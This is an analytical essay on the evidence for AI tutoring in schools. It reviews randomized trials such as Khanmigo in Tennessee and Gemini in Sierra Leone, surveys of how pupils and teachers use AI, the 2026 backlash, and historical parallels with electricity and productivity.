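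Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers in November that could credibly separate the effects of AI from other causes, up from 20 in its previous review. Five of the new papers tested AI with pupils in American schools; the earlier review had found none that did. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average effect is near the top of the range for older software.

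One of the strongest school results comes from Sierra Leone, where Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils to ordinary teaching or to lessons that used Google's Gemini model in a tutoring mode. After eight weeks the Gemini classes were 0.258 SD ahead. The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to larger than that of human tutors. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests.

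The teachers in Sierra Leone built the tutor into their lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils share a device in pairs, then led a discussion and summed up the main points. They used Gemini in about half of their lessons, and 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours. The average class logged about 15 hours in roughly two months, while the Tennessee pupils averaged 10.8 hours in the entire second school year.

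Pupils in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The effect grew by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation in starting score. If this pattern holds generally, AI tutors will raise the average but widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. It would also help explain why the Tennessee pupils, whom schools chose because they were behind, gained less.

Oreopoulos and Low report an even larger effect, about 0.36 SD, from a study in eleven schools in Ghana. Pupils there used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a Harvard experiment in which physics students took one lesson in a well-run classroom and another from an AI tutor that their teachers had built for the course. Students learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, according to a test they took immediately afterwards. The experiment covered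 only two lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

In other successful trials, the AI worked through a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils on Eedi, a British platform for mathematics practice. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a text chat in which an AI system drafted messages for a human tutor to approve or change. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after AI-drafted help, compared with 60.7% after help from a human alone and 56.2% after a written hint.

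The 5.5-percentage-point difference between AI-drafted and purely human help has an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI may have had no advantage. But it was probably at least as good as the human tutors, who approved about three-quarters of its messages with almost no changes. They most often stepped in to stop the AI from asking more questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "Can I go now?" In Tennessee, Khanmigo had no human tutor to change its questions in this way.

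Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford system, also helped human tutors by suggesting what to say next. In a trial with about 1,800 pupils, it raised the share who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors benefited most. This suggests that AI can make inexpensive tutors better, but it is weak evidence that AI can replace them, because every pupil still had a human tutor.

*StudentBench*, published in September 2026, tested more recent models working without human help. Northcutt and his colleagues gave 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos. Participants took practice versions of the GRE, an American graduate admission test, before and after. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The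 difference between AI and human tutors was about half a point. The two were statistically equivalent in mathematics, but the verbal results were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

The cheapest model cost about seven cents per session, while Northcutt and colleagues put the price of a human tutor at $75 an hour. Khan's forecast of a good tutor for everyone therefore looks achievable in terms of cost and the quality of the explanations. But the researchers had dropped sessions in which students made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other browser tabs. Dropping those sessions is a sensible way to measure how well a model teaches a student who is paying attention, but it also removes the behavior that mattered most in Tennessee.

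### When AI does the work instead

AI can also reduce learning, which was hardly a danger with film or radio. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave Turkish high-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved many more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers. These pupils did even better on the practice problems, and on the exam they did about as well as pupils who had practiced without AI.

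Contractor and Reyes found a more encouraging result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although this estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

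Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, but about seven had it write the essay. Graders rated the essays from this small group 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Because the group was so small, Contractor and Reyes looked for other evidence. They found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners toward using AI as a tutor. In four of them, those learners later did better on tests than people who had used the same AI freely.

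The results in Turkey and the American laboratory therefore probably differed less because of the model than because of what the learners wanted from it. The undergraduates knew they would soon take a test and had nothing else to do for 35 minutes, while a pupil with homework due in the morning has more reason to copy the answer.

The results of two large university trials, released in autumn 2026, also point in opposite directions. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors added the university's AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the tutor, and students in those sections also did much less on the course website. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower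 with the tutor, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, welcomed the trial because most instructors are otherwise running their own uncontrolled experiments with AI. The result is a serious warning, but the exact figure is uncertain. Grades depend on who is marking, and with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict ones could noticeably change the result. Students may also have been less active on the course website because they were asking the AI tutor questions instead of searching the course pages.

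A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain of 0.26 to 0.32 SD. The trial ran for three semesters and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and business subjects. The result is more convincing than one based on coursework because students took the exams used to measure learning without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

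The instructors in this trial designed their own AI tools, with technical help. Some built tutors that made students attempt a problem before getting help, some built exam practice, and others had students interview a simulated manager or customer. Li and colleagues think the instructors' role in the design explains the difference from earlier studies, because instructors know where their own students struggle. That is plausible, but they did not compare these tools with a standard chatbot in the same classes. Instructors who agree to design an AI tool are also likely to be more enthusiastic than most. Even with these instructors, use was uneven, and one said that some students used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once".

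### Why supervised trials give larger effects

The table sets some of these trials side by side. The trials used different tests, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Trial | Time | How students came to use the AI | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Two lessons | It taught the lesson | Immediately afterwards, on the lesson | About twice the gain from a class |
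| Northcutt and colleagues | One hour | Volunteers in a set session | Immediately afterwards | Six points above no tutoring |
| Contractor and Reyes | 35 minutes | Optional, in a supervised laboratory | One week later | 0.21 SD |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Eight weeks | Teachers built lessons around it | Based on the curriculum | 0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Whole terms | Instructors built it into the course | Course exams without AI | 0.26 to 0.32 SD |
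| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | Pupils had to open the chat | General mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

The most important reason for the differences is how much students used the tools. In a laboratory, someone sets aside the time, sets up the computer and tells the student what to do. The Tennessee timetable allowed more than two hours of practice a week, but assemblies, tests, absences and competing lessons cut this to about half an hour on average. Some pupils had also left the remedial sessions.

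In the second year, pupils averaged 10.8 hours of practice, and each hour added about 0.008 SD, for a measured gain of about 0.08 SD. If they had practiced for two hours in each of the 20 weeks that the schools had set aside for the program, 40 hours in total, they would have gained about 0.32 SD at the same rate, as much as pupils usually gain from human tutors. The rate would probably fall as the hours increased, so this is an upper limit, but the rough calculation suggests that these pupils lost more learning from missed practice than from any weakness in the software.

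The choice of test matters almost as much. Suppose a lesson on triangles helps pupils answer five more questions correctly on a ten-question triangle test given that afternoon. That would be an enormous gain. But a 50-question test of the whole year's mathematics might include only two questions about triangles, so the same lesson would barely raise scores. Bloom's experiments used narrow tests, like the one on triangles. The Tennessee researchers used a general test that the district gave to all its pupils three times a year.

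Trials also differ in what the comparison group did. The control group in *StudentBench* watched videos unrelated to the GRE, so almost any teaching would have produced better results. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other educational software with at least some of the comparison pupils. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, and software tends to have larger effects where the usual teaching is weak.

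Finally, studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Eedi, the company behind the British platform, has warned that for ten positive papers there may be a hundred unpublished studies that found nothing. It ran two trials of its platform, and the second found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In the successful first trial, teachers used the platform's data in class, for example by starting the next day with the homework question that most pupils had got wrong. In the second, only a third of the teachers used Eedi in class, and most set the homework without following it up.

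A trial's length does not always predict the size of its effect. The university trial by Li and colleagues lasted whole terms and still showed a substantial gain. In that trial and in Sierra Leone, the teachers had decided what the AI was for and built it into their courses. A forecaster should therefore ask who will make sure pupils use a tool before asking how good it is. Someone who had applied the average of 0.19 SD from the 14 experiments to Tennessee would have predicted two to three times the actual gain.

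### Khan's reassessment and the new Khanmigo

Khan had largely accepted the problem before the Tennessee results came out. In April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event". Some readers concluded that AI tutoring had failed. Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had not said that. He wrote that he had meant the first version had not changed learning as much as many people had hoped. He added that some of what he had imagined would take longer and some might never work.

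Khan has reviewed his own forecast more candidly than Edison or Negroponte ever did, and he has also changed it. In 2023 he expected the AI tutor itself to transform education, but he now presents it as a useful part of a practice program that already worked.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan praised the trial and asked readers to focus on the figure of 0.14 SD. He correctly pointed out that most of the comparison pupils had other software, so the trial measured his program's effect relative to the alternatives. The researchers calculated the 0.14 by dividing the average effect on all pupils, 0.084 SD, by the share of time that pupils spent in the program, which was 61%. Khan, however, described it as the gain of pupils who had stayed in the sessions all year.

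That calculation assumes pupils who left the program got no further benefit from it. If they kept some of what they had learned, part of the average gain came from them, and the figure for those who stayed should be lower than 0.14. Khan, however, suggested it could have been even higher. The figure covers Khan Academy and Khanmigo together. The 0.06 to 0.08 SD is a better guide to what a district would gain by adopting them.

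His best defense is that the product has changed. The version that Tennessee pupils used came out in 2023, when language models still often made mistakes in school mathematics. Models are much better now. Pupils can speak to them and show them diagrams, and some of the models in *StudentBench* taught as well as expert tutors. A trial that began in 2024 can't show what a tutor built on late-2026 models would achieve.

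But better answers will help only pupils who ask for them, and in Tennessee the main problem was that pupils did not ask. Khan Academy has therefore changed when the tutor appears as well as how it works. In the new version, Khanmigo offers little help before a pupil has tried a problem, but after a wrong answer it opens by itself and works through the mistake with the pupil. Khan told Barshay that he also plans to let pupils earn credit for correcting a mistake with its help. All the districts that work with Khan Academy are due to use the new design this school year.

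One result from the Tennessee trial is discouraging. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the old Khanmigo open automatically soon after a page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The new version may do better because it waits for a mistake, and a window that opens before a pupil needs help is easy to ignore. In a related experiment with a single class, the researchers required some pupils to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but a week later the benefit was small and uncertain.

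More informative results should arrive within about a year. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial of a new AI tutor with 1,525 pupils in ten British secondary schools. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger trial of Eedi, with about 5,900 pupils, that will run for the whole 2026–27 school year. Both will use a standardized mathematics test that was not designed around the tutor. A gain of more than 0.20 SD in the year-long trial would exceed the usual range for practice software, and would be the first good evidence that an AI tutor can do so over a full year in ordinary schools.

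## Is AI spreading differently from earlier teaching technologies?

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at the same age, mainly because people can use it without waiting for a school or an employer to buy anything. The history of film, radio and classroom computers is therefore a poor guide to how many pupils will have access to AI, though it is a better guide to the spread of AI products that schools buy and teachers have to fit into lessons.

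### How many people use AI, and how often

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used chatbots, about 30% used one every day, and 54% had used one for schoolwork. But only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some of it that way, 23% a little and 45% none.

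Students' use of AI for schoolwork is still growing. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026) presents results from RAND's survey panel of students from middle school to college. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Zimmermann's *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* reports that seven in ten teenagers used AI for schoolwork in a survey of 1,017 released in August 2026. Pew's figures seem to show even faster growth, from 26% of teenagers in 2024 to 54% later, but the 2024 question covered only ChatGPT and the later figure covers all chatbots, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026).

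Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* and found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The question covered any past use, so the 94% measures how many students have tried AI but not how much they rely on it.

American teachers took up AI quickly, but adoption may then have leveled off. RAND's *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* reports that nearly one in five used it for teaching in autumn 2023. Gallup found that 60% used it for their work in 2024–25, and Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reports that 32% did so at least weekly, most often to prepare lessons or make worksheets. A year later, 59% used AI for their work, according to Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say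 It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026). One flat year is weak evidence that adoption has stopped growing, and the teachers who use AI may be using it more.

Estimates of teachers' AI use also depend heavily on who conducts the survey. For 2024–25, the year of Gallup's 60% figure, the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85% of teachers used AI, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Comparing Gallup's figure for one year with the Center's for the next would give the false impression of a surge.

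Workers' use of generative AI is still rising. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that 33% of American workers used it for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same survey, 39% had used it in the past week, but it assisted with only about 6% of working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Gallup found similar use in February 2026, when half of employees used AI at work and 13% used it daily, as Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reported. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes this use as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

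### Compared with computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared technologies at the same age by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. They also modeled their questions on those about computers in a 1984 government survey.

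| Technology | Years since launch | Any use | For work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20% | — | — |
| Internet, 2002 | 7 | 60% | — | — |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 2 | 40% | 27% | 34% |

AI use at work was roughly level with that of the personal computer, and AI's lead came from people using it in their own time. The later, published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate of the overall share of working-age adults using AI in 2024 to 45% and put AI ahead of the computer at work too. By 2025 the share was about 55%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*.

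OpenAI's own counts show the same growth on a larger scale. The company reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and, in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap*, a total of 1.2 billion weekly users.

None of these comparisons covers schools, where AI's lead is less clear. In autumn 1998, three and a half years after the internet opened to commerce, 51% of American classrooms were connected to it. At the same point for AI, in spring 2026, about 59% of teachers had used it during the school year. The classroom figure measures only access, so teachers are further along with AI than they were with the internet, but American schools adopted the internet at a roughly similar speed.

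### Pupils bring AI with them

Most earlier teaching machines first failed to reach students because too few schools bought them, but students can use a chatbot without their school buying it. In the Connected Learning Alliance's *AI and Education* (2026), Michelle Ciccone and Roderic Crooks recall that students were producing essays with ChatGPT before teachers understood what it could do.

School guidance on AI still lags behind its use. In early 2026, only 18% of American teachers had received formal guidance on using AI, and 34% had received no guidance at all (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). According to Stanford's AI Index, four in five American students used AI for schoolwork, while half of schools had no AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*).

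This is what Reich means by an arrival technology, and it almost completely removes the old problem of access. It does much less to get pupils using the AI products that schools choose. Arizona spent $1.5 million on Khanmigo, and by October 2025 the state said 170,000 pupils, or 16% of those in its public schools, were using it, according to K-12 Dive. Indiana paid for AI tutoring in 112 schools in 2023–24 and found that pupils used it less than the schools had requested, partly because the launch was rushed and training came late. In Tennessee, most pupils who had Khanmigo open seldom wrote to it.

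AI in schools belongs to two reference classes, and a forecast for one is of little use for predicting the other. The chatbot on a pupil's phone resembles the web and the smartphone, while the tutoring program on a district's laptops resembles the practice software that districts were already buying.

### It costs little to try

AI's low price removes another obstacle, one that held back One Laptop per Child. Bick and colleagues think cost helps explain why AI use outside work spread so much faster than computer use did, because many AI products are free and early computers were expensive.

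But the same low price makes adoption weaker evidence that people value the product. A family that bought a computer in 1984 spent a good deal of money and presumably expected to use it, whereas a teenager who tries a chatbot once gives up only a minute. Free online courses had already shown that signing up can be weak evidence of value. Bick and colleagues warn that equal adoption of AI and computers at work does not imply equal benefits.

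Students' use of AI is unequal even though free versions are available. Among British undergraduates, 59% of those from better-off households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Stephenson and Armstrong could not explain the gap, since cost alone should not produce it.

### It does the work as well as teaching it

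Pupils had little reason of their own to use teaching machines and soon tired of them. They have a reason to use a chatbot because it can finish their essays, so AI largely avoids the problem of low use. But letting a chatbot do the work can also stop pupils learning, as the Turkish experiment with an ordinary chatbot showed.

Zimmermann found that 63% of the teenagers who used AI had used it to get answers to their schoolwork. 77% had used it for help without direct answers, such as brainstorming or checking their work, so many had done both. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked British undergraduates what made them more likely to use AI, 47% chose improving the quality of their work and 45% chose saving time. Only 19% said they learned more with AI than without it.

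Regular use of film, radio or classroom computers was a reasonable sign that pupils at least had a chance to learn from them, but regular use of AI is not. A pupil who consults a chatbot every evening may be getting the patient tutor that Suppes predicted in 1966, or may be handing in its work without reading it, and both would be counted the same in a survey of how often pupils use AI.

### It improves after schools buy it

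Schools used to be stuck with the technology they had bought, even after it became obsolete. Now, when an AI company releases a better model, pupils can use it the same day on the laptops they already own.

AI's continuing improvement is the best reason to think it could break the pattern. But computers also improved enormously between 1984 and 2000, and Cuban still found that few Silicon Valley teachers routinely taught with them. Knewton could update its online software at any time, and the company still failed.

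A better model helps where poor answers were the obstacle, but it can't supervise a class of seven-year-olds or help a pupil who never opens it. Improvement also creates problems for schools, because each new model is better at doing homework and can make last year's rules out of date. Teachers told Ciccone that "the technology is moving too fast" for them to stop and think. Still, no earlier teaching technology improved so much within four years of its launch, so the record cannot show whether enough improvement would eventually overcome the remaining obstacles. A tutor good enough that pupils sought it out in their free time would be unlike any earlier teaching technology.

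### What AI has done to homework and grades

AI has already changed schoolwork in ways that have little to do with tutoring. Among the British undergraduates, 65% said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. The share who had included unedited AI-generated text in assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey. These students may have done so only once, so the share of essays written by AI is probably lower. In Pew's survey, 59% of American teenagers thought pupils at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often, though this measures their beliefs about classmates rather than actual cheating.

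Undetected AI writing makes essay grades a weaker measure of what pupils understand. Suppose half of a class understands a topic, and that without AI 80% of those pupils would write a good essay, compared with 30% of the others. A teacher who reads a good essay can then be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, sure that its author understands the topic. If AI raises the two shares to 90% and 75%, the figure falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%, which is close to the 50% expected without reading the essay. This is why many teachers have gone back to supervised writing on paper.

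This harms honest students too. Fear that their university would accuse them of cheating put more British students off AI than any other risk, though fewer worried about it than a year earlier. Students and schools also disagree about what counts as cheating. Most of the students RAND surveyed thought it was cheating to get homework answers directly from AI, but not to use it for brainstorming or looking up facts, according to K-12 Dive.

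Some teachers have tried to build AI into assignments instead of keeping it out. In a large writing course at the University of California, Irvine, Crooks taught students to use AI as an editor and rewarded them for improving on its drafts. One student reported that the course "made me start to hate writing". Redesigning a course this way also takes a lot of work, and Ciccone and Crooks point out that teachers get no extra pay or time for it.

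Promoters had promised pupils a tutor, but many schools first responded to AI by changing their tests. A forecaster who assessed AI only on access, use, replacement and learning gain would have missed most of this response.

### What people expect AI to do to schools

RAND reports that in 2023–24 more than 90% of a large sample of American school superintendents agreed that AI "will transform the way we educate students within five years". This prediction has a deadline of around 2029 but no test of what counts as transformed. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) describes an NPR/Ipsos poll in which most teachers expected AI to matter more than computers or the internet did. A majority also worried that AI was making it harder for pupils to learn to think for themselves. Neither computers nor the internet replaced teachers or clearly raised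 achievement, so AI could matter more than either and still disappoint its promoters.

In *The Broken Record*, an issue of her newsletter Second Breakfast, Audrey Watters puts the odds of the promised transformation at zero. She writes that there will be no AI tutor revolution, just as there was none with MOOCs, personalized learning, computer-assisted instruction or teaching machines. She quotes the mathematics educator Dan Meyer, who thinks AI tutors will fall short, as MOOCs did, because "it's humans who help humans do hard things". The low use of Khanmigo supports Meyer, and so do the trials in which AI did well with a teacher organizing the lesson. But four earlier failures can't justify odds of zero, especially when AI lacks some of the older technologies' faults.

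Benjamin Riley, who founded the venture Cognitive Resonance to explain how human minds and AI differ, reached a similar view early. The headline of *Benjamin Riley*, a 2024 interview in The 74, calls AI another education-technology promise "destined to fail". In *Generative AI in Education*, Riley asks schools to slow down and complains that powerful people in education seem unwilling to consider whether a new technology's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education and has debated Riley, is more hopeful. She sees AI as a chance to redesign schools that already serve many pupils badly, so she sees drawbacks to waiting as well.

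Part of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "inevitable". Cognitive Resonance's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education* sensibly advises skeptics to first ask enthusiasts what their premise is. If the premise is that pupils will use chatbots, it has largely come true, and no school could have prevented it. But that doesn't mean schools have to buy AI tutors or build lessons around them, and Riley wants schools to delay that decision.

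Reich's forecast of wide access and small, slow benefits lies between these positions, and the evidence so far fits it best.

People who expect AI to replace teachers can point to its price and to *StudentBench*, in which it matched expert human tutors in mathematics. When Pew asked teenagers to compare AI with people at several tasks, teaching a skill was the only one at which more of them expected AI to do better (about a third) than worse (about a quarter). Alpha School already runs without academic teachers, though it still has other adults. Michael Pershan, a mathematics educator whom Watters quotes, thinks the school's real innovation is its belief that pupils should finish academic work as quickly and painlessly as possible. If he is right, the spread of such schools will depend on how many parents share that belief as well as on how good the software is.

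Most teachers seem to want something more limited. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, interviewed 22 teachers in a large district that had encouraged them to use AI since 2023. The teachers welcomed help with routine tasks, worried about what would be lost if they handed over the intellectual and personal parts of the job, and set their own limits. The sample was small, and the teachers had volunteered.

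### The backlash of 2026

Sal Khan told the journalist Erik Ofgang in February 2023 that AI was "the most epoch of the epochs". In November 2026, Ofgang wrote in *Everyone Hates AI. Where Did Schools Go Wrong?* that much of the early goodwill had gone. A North Carolina family is suing Google, alleging that their 13-year-old daughter's conversations with AI on a school-issued device contributed to a mental health crisis. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 survey for IBM, only 16% of parents said schools were adapting well to AI, and 40% thought schools should offer classes in AI literacy.

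Ciccone and Crooks doubt that a change in public opinion will much affect whether schools invest in AI. But K-12 Dive reports growing political momentum to limit education technology, including AI tools, particularly for younger pupils. That momentum could slow the states' tutoring pilots. School phone bans show that governments can restrict a technology even after nearly every teenager owns it, though the effect is limited because pupils can use their phones again when school ends.

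Disapproval has not yet reduced pupils' use of AI. Between May and December 2025, the share of students using AI for homework rose, even as the share of high-school pupils who worried that it harmed critical thinking grew from 55% to 65%, Education Week reported in March 2026. A Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 gives more reason to think that use may be levelling off. About half used AI at least weekly, and Gallup concluded that "adoption is plateauing, enthusiasm is declining, and skepticism is rising", according to Education Week in April. But many people in that age group have left school, and in the later survey of teenagers, seven in ten still used AI for schoolwork.

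The backlash is therefore more likely to limit the use of AI that schools provide than of AI that pupils find for themselves. Schools could still reduce pupils' own use indirectly. If teachers set less homework and do more of their testing under supervision, pupils will have fewer assignments to give a chatbot, so the share who use AI for schoolwork could fall even if they like it as much as ever.

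## Does the school record tell us anything about AI and work?

The school record is a reasonable guide to how slowly AI might change the way people work, because firms, like schools, often need years to reorganize around a new tool. It is a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eventually replace, because teaching machines have replaced hardly any teachers, while other machines have replaced nearly all telephone operators, elevator operators and typists.

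### Where schools and firms differ

A firm that buys AI software faces much the same problem as a school. Suppose a bank takes ten days to decide on a business loan, and a loan officer spends one of those days writing a report. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the decision still takes about nine days, because the rest of the time is spent waiting for documents and signatures. To save more time, the bank has to change who approves what, and some of the people who now approve loans will object.

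But a firm has stronger reasons to go through with the change. A bank may lose customers if a rival can decide in two days. Roughly 8% of American firms with employees close in a typical year, compared with 1% or 2% of public schools, which often close because too few children live nearby. A school that doubled what its pupils learned could not take over the next district. Firms can also count sales, costs and errors every month, whereas a school may need a year and a good comparison group to tell whether a new method worked.

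Change can also come from new firms. A start-up can organize itself around AI from its first day, without persuading anyone to give up an old routine, and then take customers from firms that change more slowly. New schools can also organize themselves around AI, as Alpha School has, but most children attend the school their district runs.

Some employers, such as hospitals, courts and government offices, are more like schools than banks. They seldom lose work to rivals, find it hard to measure quality, and follow strict rules about who may do what. Their experience with AI should therefore be closer to the school record than a software company's will be.

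### How factories took up electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David thought the history of electricity could explain why. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he notes that Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, yet electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of American factories' mechanical power at the end of that decade. The share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not pass half until around 1920. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, it was about 78%, according to Devine (1983).

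Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been built around steam. A single large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with electric motors that each drove a group of machines, but they kept the shafts, belts, and factory layout. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, run one without running the rest, and build lighter, single-story factories. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s as unit drive spread.

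David also points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after more than half of producers have adopted it. Suppose a new method saves a fraction *c* of production costs and a share *d* of output comes from factories that use it. The average cost, compared with the old method, is 1 − *cd*. If *d* follows a logistic curve with growth rate *r* and a ceiling of 100%, productivity grows at the rate

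*rcd*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *cd*)

If the method cuts costs by 20%, productivity grows fastest when *d* is about 53%. When *d* is only 5%, productivity grows about a sixth as fast, even though use of the method is spreading at close to its highest percentage rate. A technology can therefore spread quickly while having little effect on the whole economy.

The early spread of computers looked similar. From 1899 to 1914, the power of the motors that drove individual machines and tools grew by 26.2% a year relative to all mechanical power in American factories. From 1979 to 1997, the services of computers grew by 26.4% a year relative to those of all business equipment. David warned that the match was probably a coincidence and could not be used to predict how computers would spread. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again after about ten years.

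Electricity is also an example that historians chose after it had succeeded. Like Paul Mort's timetable for new practices in schools, it can suggest how long a change might take but not whether it will happen. David used the term "technological presbyopia" for seeing a bright future clearly while overlooking the obstacles immediately ahead. Edison's failed predictions about school films show that people can also be wrong about the distant future.

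### Productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganizing costs money before it brings any return. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a week. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new software, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10%, although the ten are building something valuable that isn't counted as output. When they finish and return to production, output rises to 115. Measured productivity is now 28% above its lowest point but only 15% above where it started.

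Plotted over time, this dip and recovery looks like the letter J. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) modeled the effect for whole economies. While firms are investing in new processes and skills, official statistics miss much of that spending and so understate productivity growth. They overstate it later, when the benefits arrive. The paper estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

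The J-curve can also make a failing technology look promising, because its promoters can always say that the gains are still to come. A dip is evidence of later gains only if some early adopters have recovered.

Some American manufacturers have recovered from productivity losses that followed AI adoption. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. After adjusting for many other differences, they found that factories with AI use one standard deviation higher were about 1.3% less productive. Using a second method, they estimated a loss of about 44% for businesses that were only just willing or able to adopt AI, a figure they do not consider typical. The measured losses came partly from gaps in the accounts, but they were also real. Unfinished goods piled up, and factories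 bought more robots and cut jobs.

Early adopters that survived grew faster on average over the following years. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. Younger businesses did better than older ones, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older factories' productivity loss to the abandonment of management practices that had worked. Most of this AI was older software for tasks such as forecasting and inspecting products, so today's models may not cause losses of the same size.

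A school could hardly follow the same path. If test scores fell in the first year of a new method, parents would complain and the school board would probably end it, whereas investors can fund a company through two bad years. Competition also helps firms' average performance recover in a way that has no parallel in schools, because some of the firms that handle the change worst go out of business and drop out of the average.

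### What happened to earlier predictions about jobs

In the 1950s and 1960s, some observers expected computers and industrial automation to cause massive job losses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Congress held hearings and a presidential commission produced a multivolume report, but the issue faded in the late 1960s when unemployment fell to 3.5%.

The best-known forecast of that period came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early AI forecasts quotes his 1957 statement that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that scores predictions about AI, counts this prediction as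 wrong because no machine in 1985 came close.

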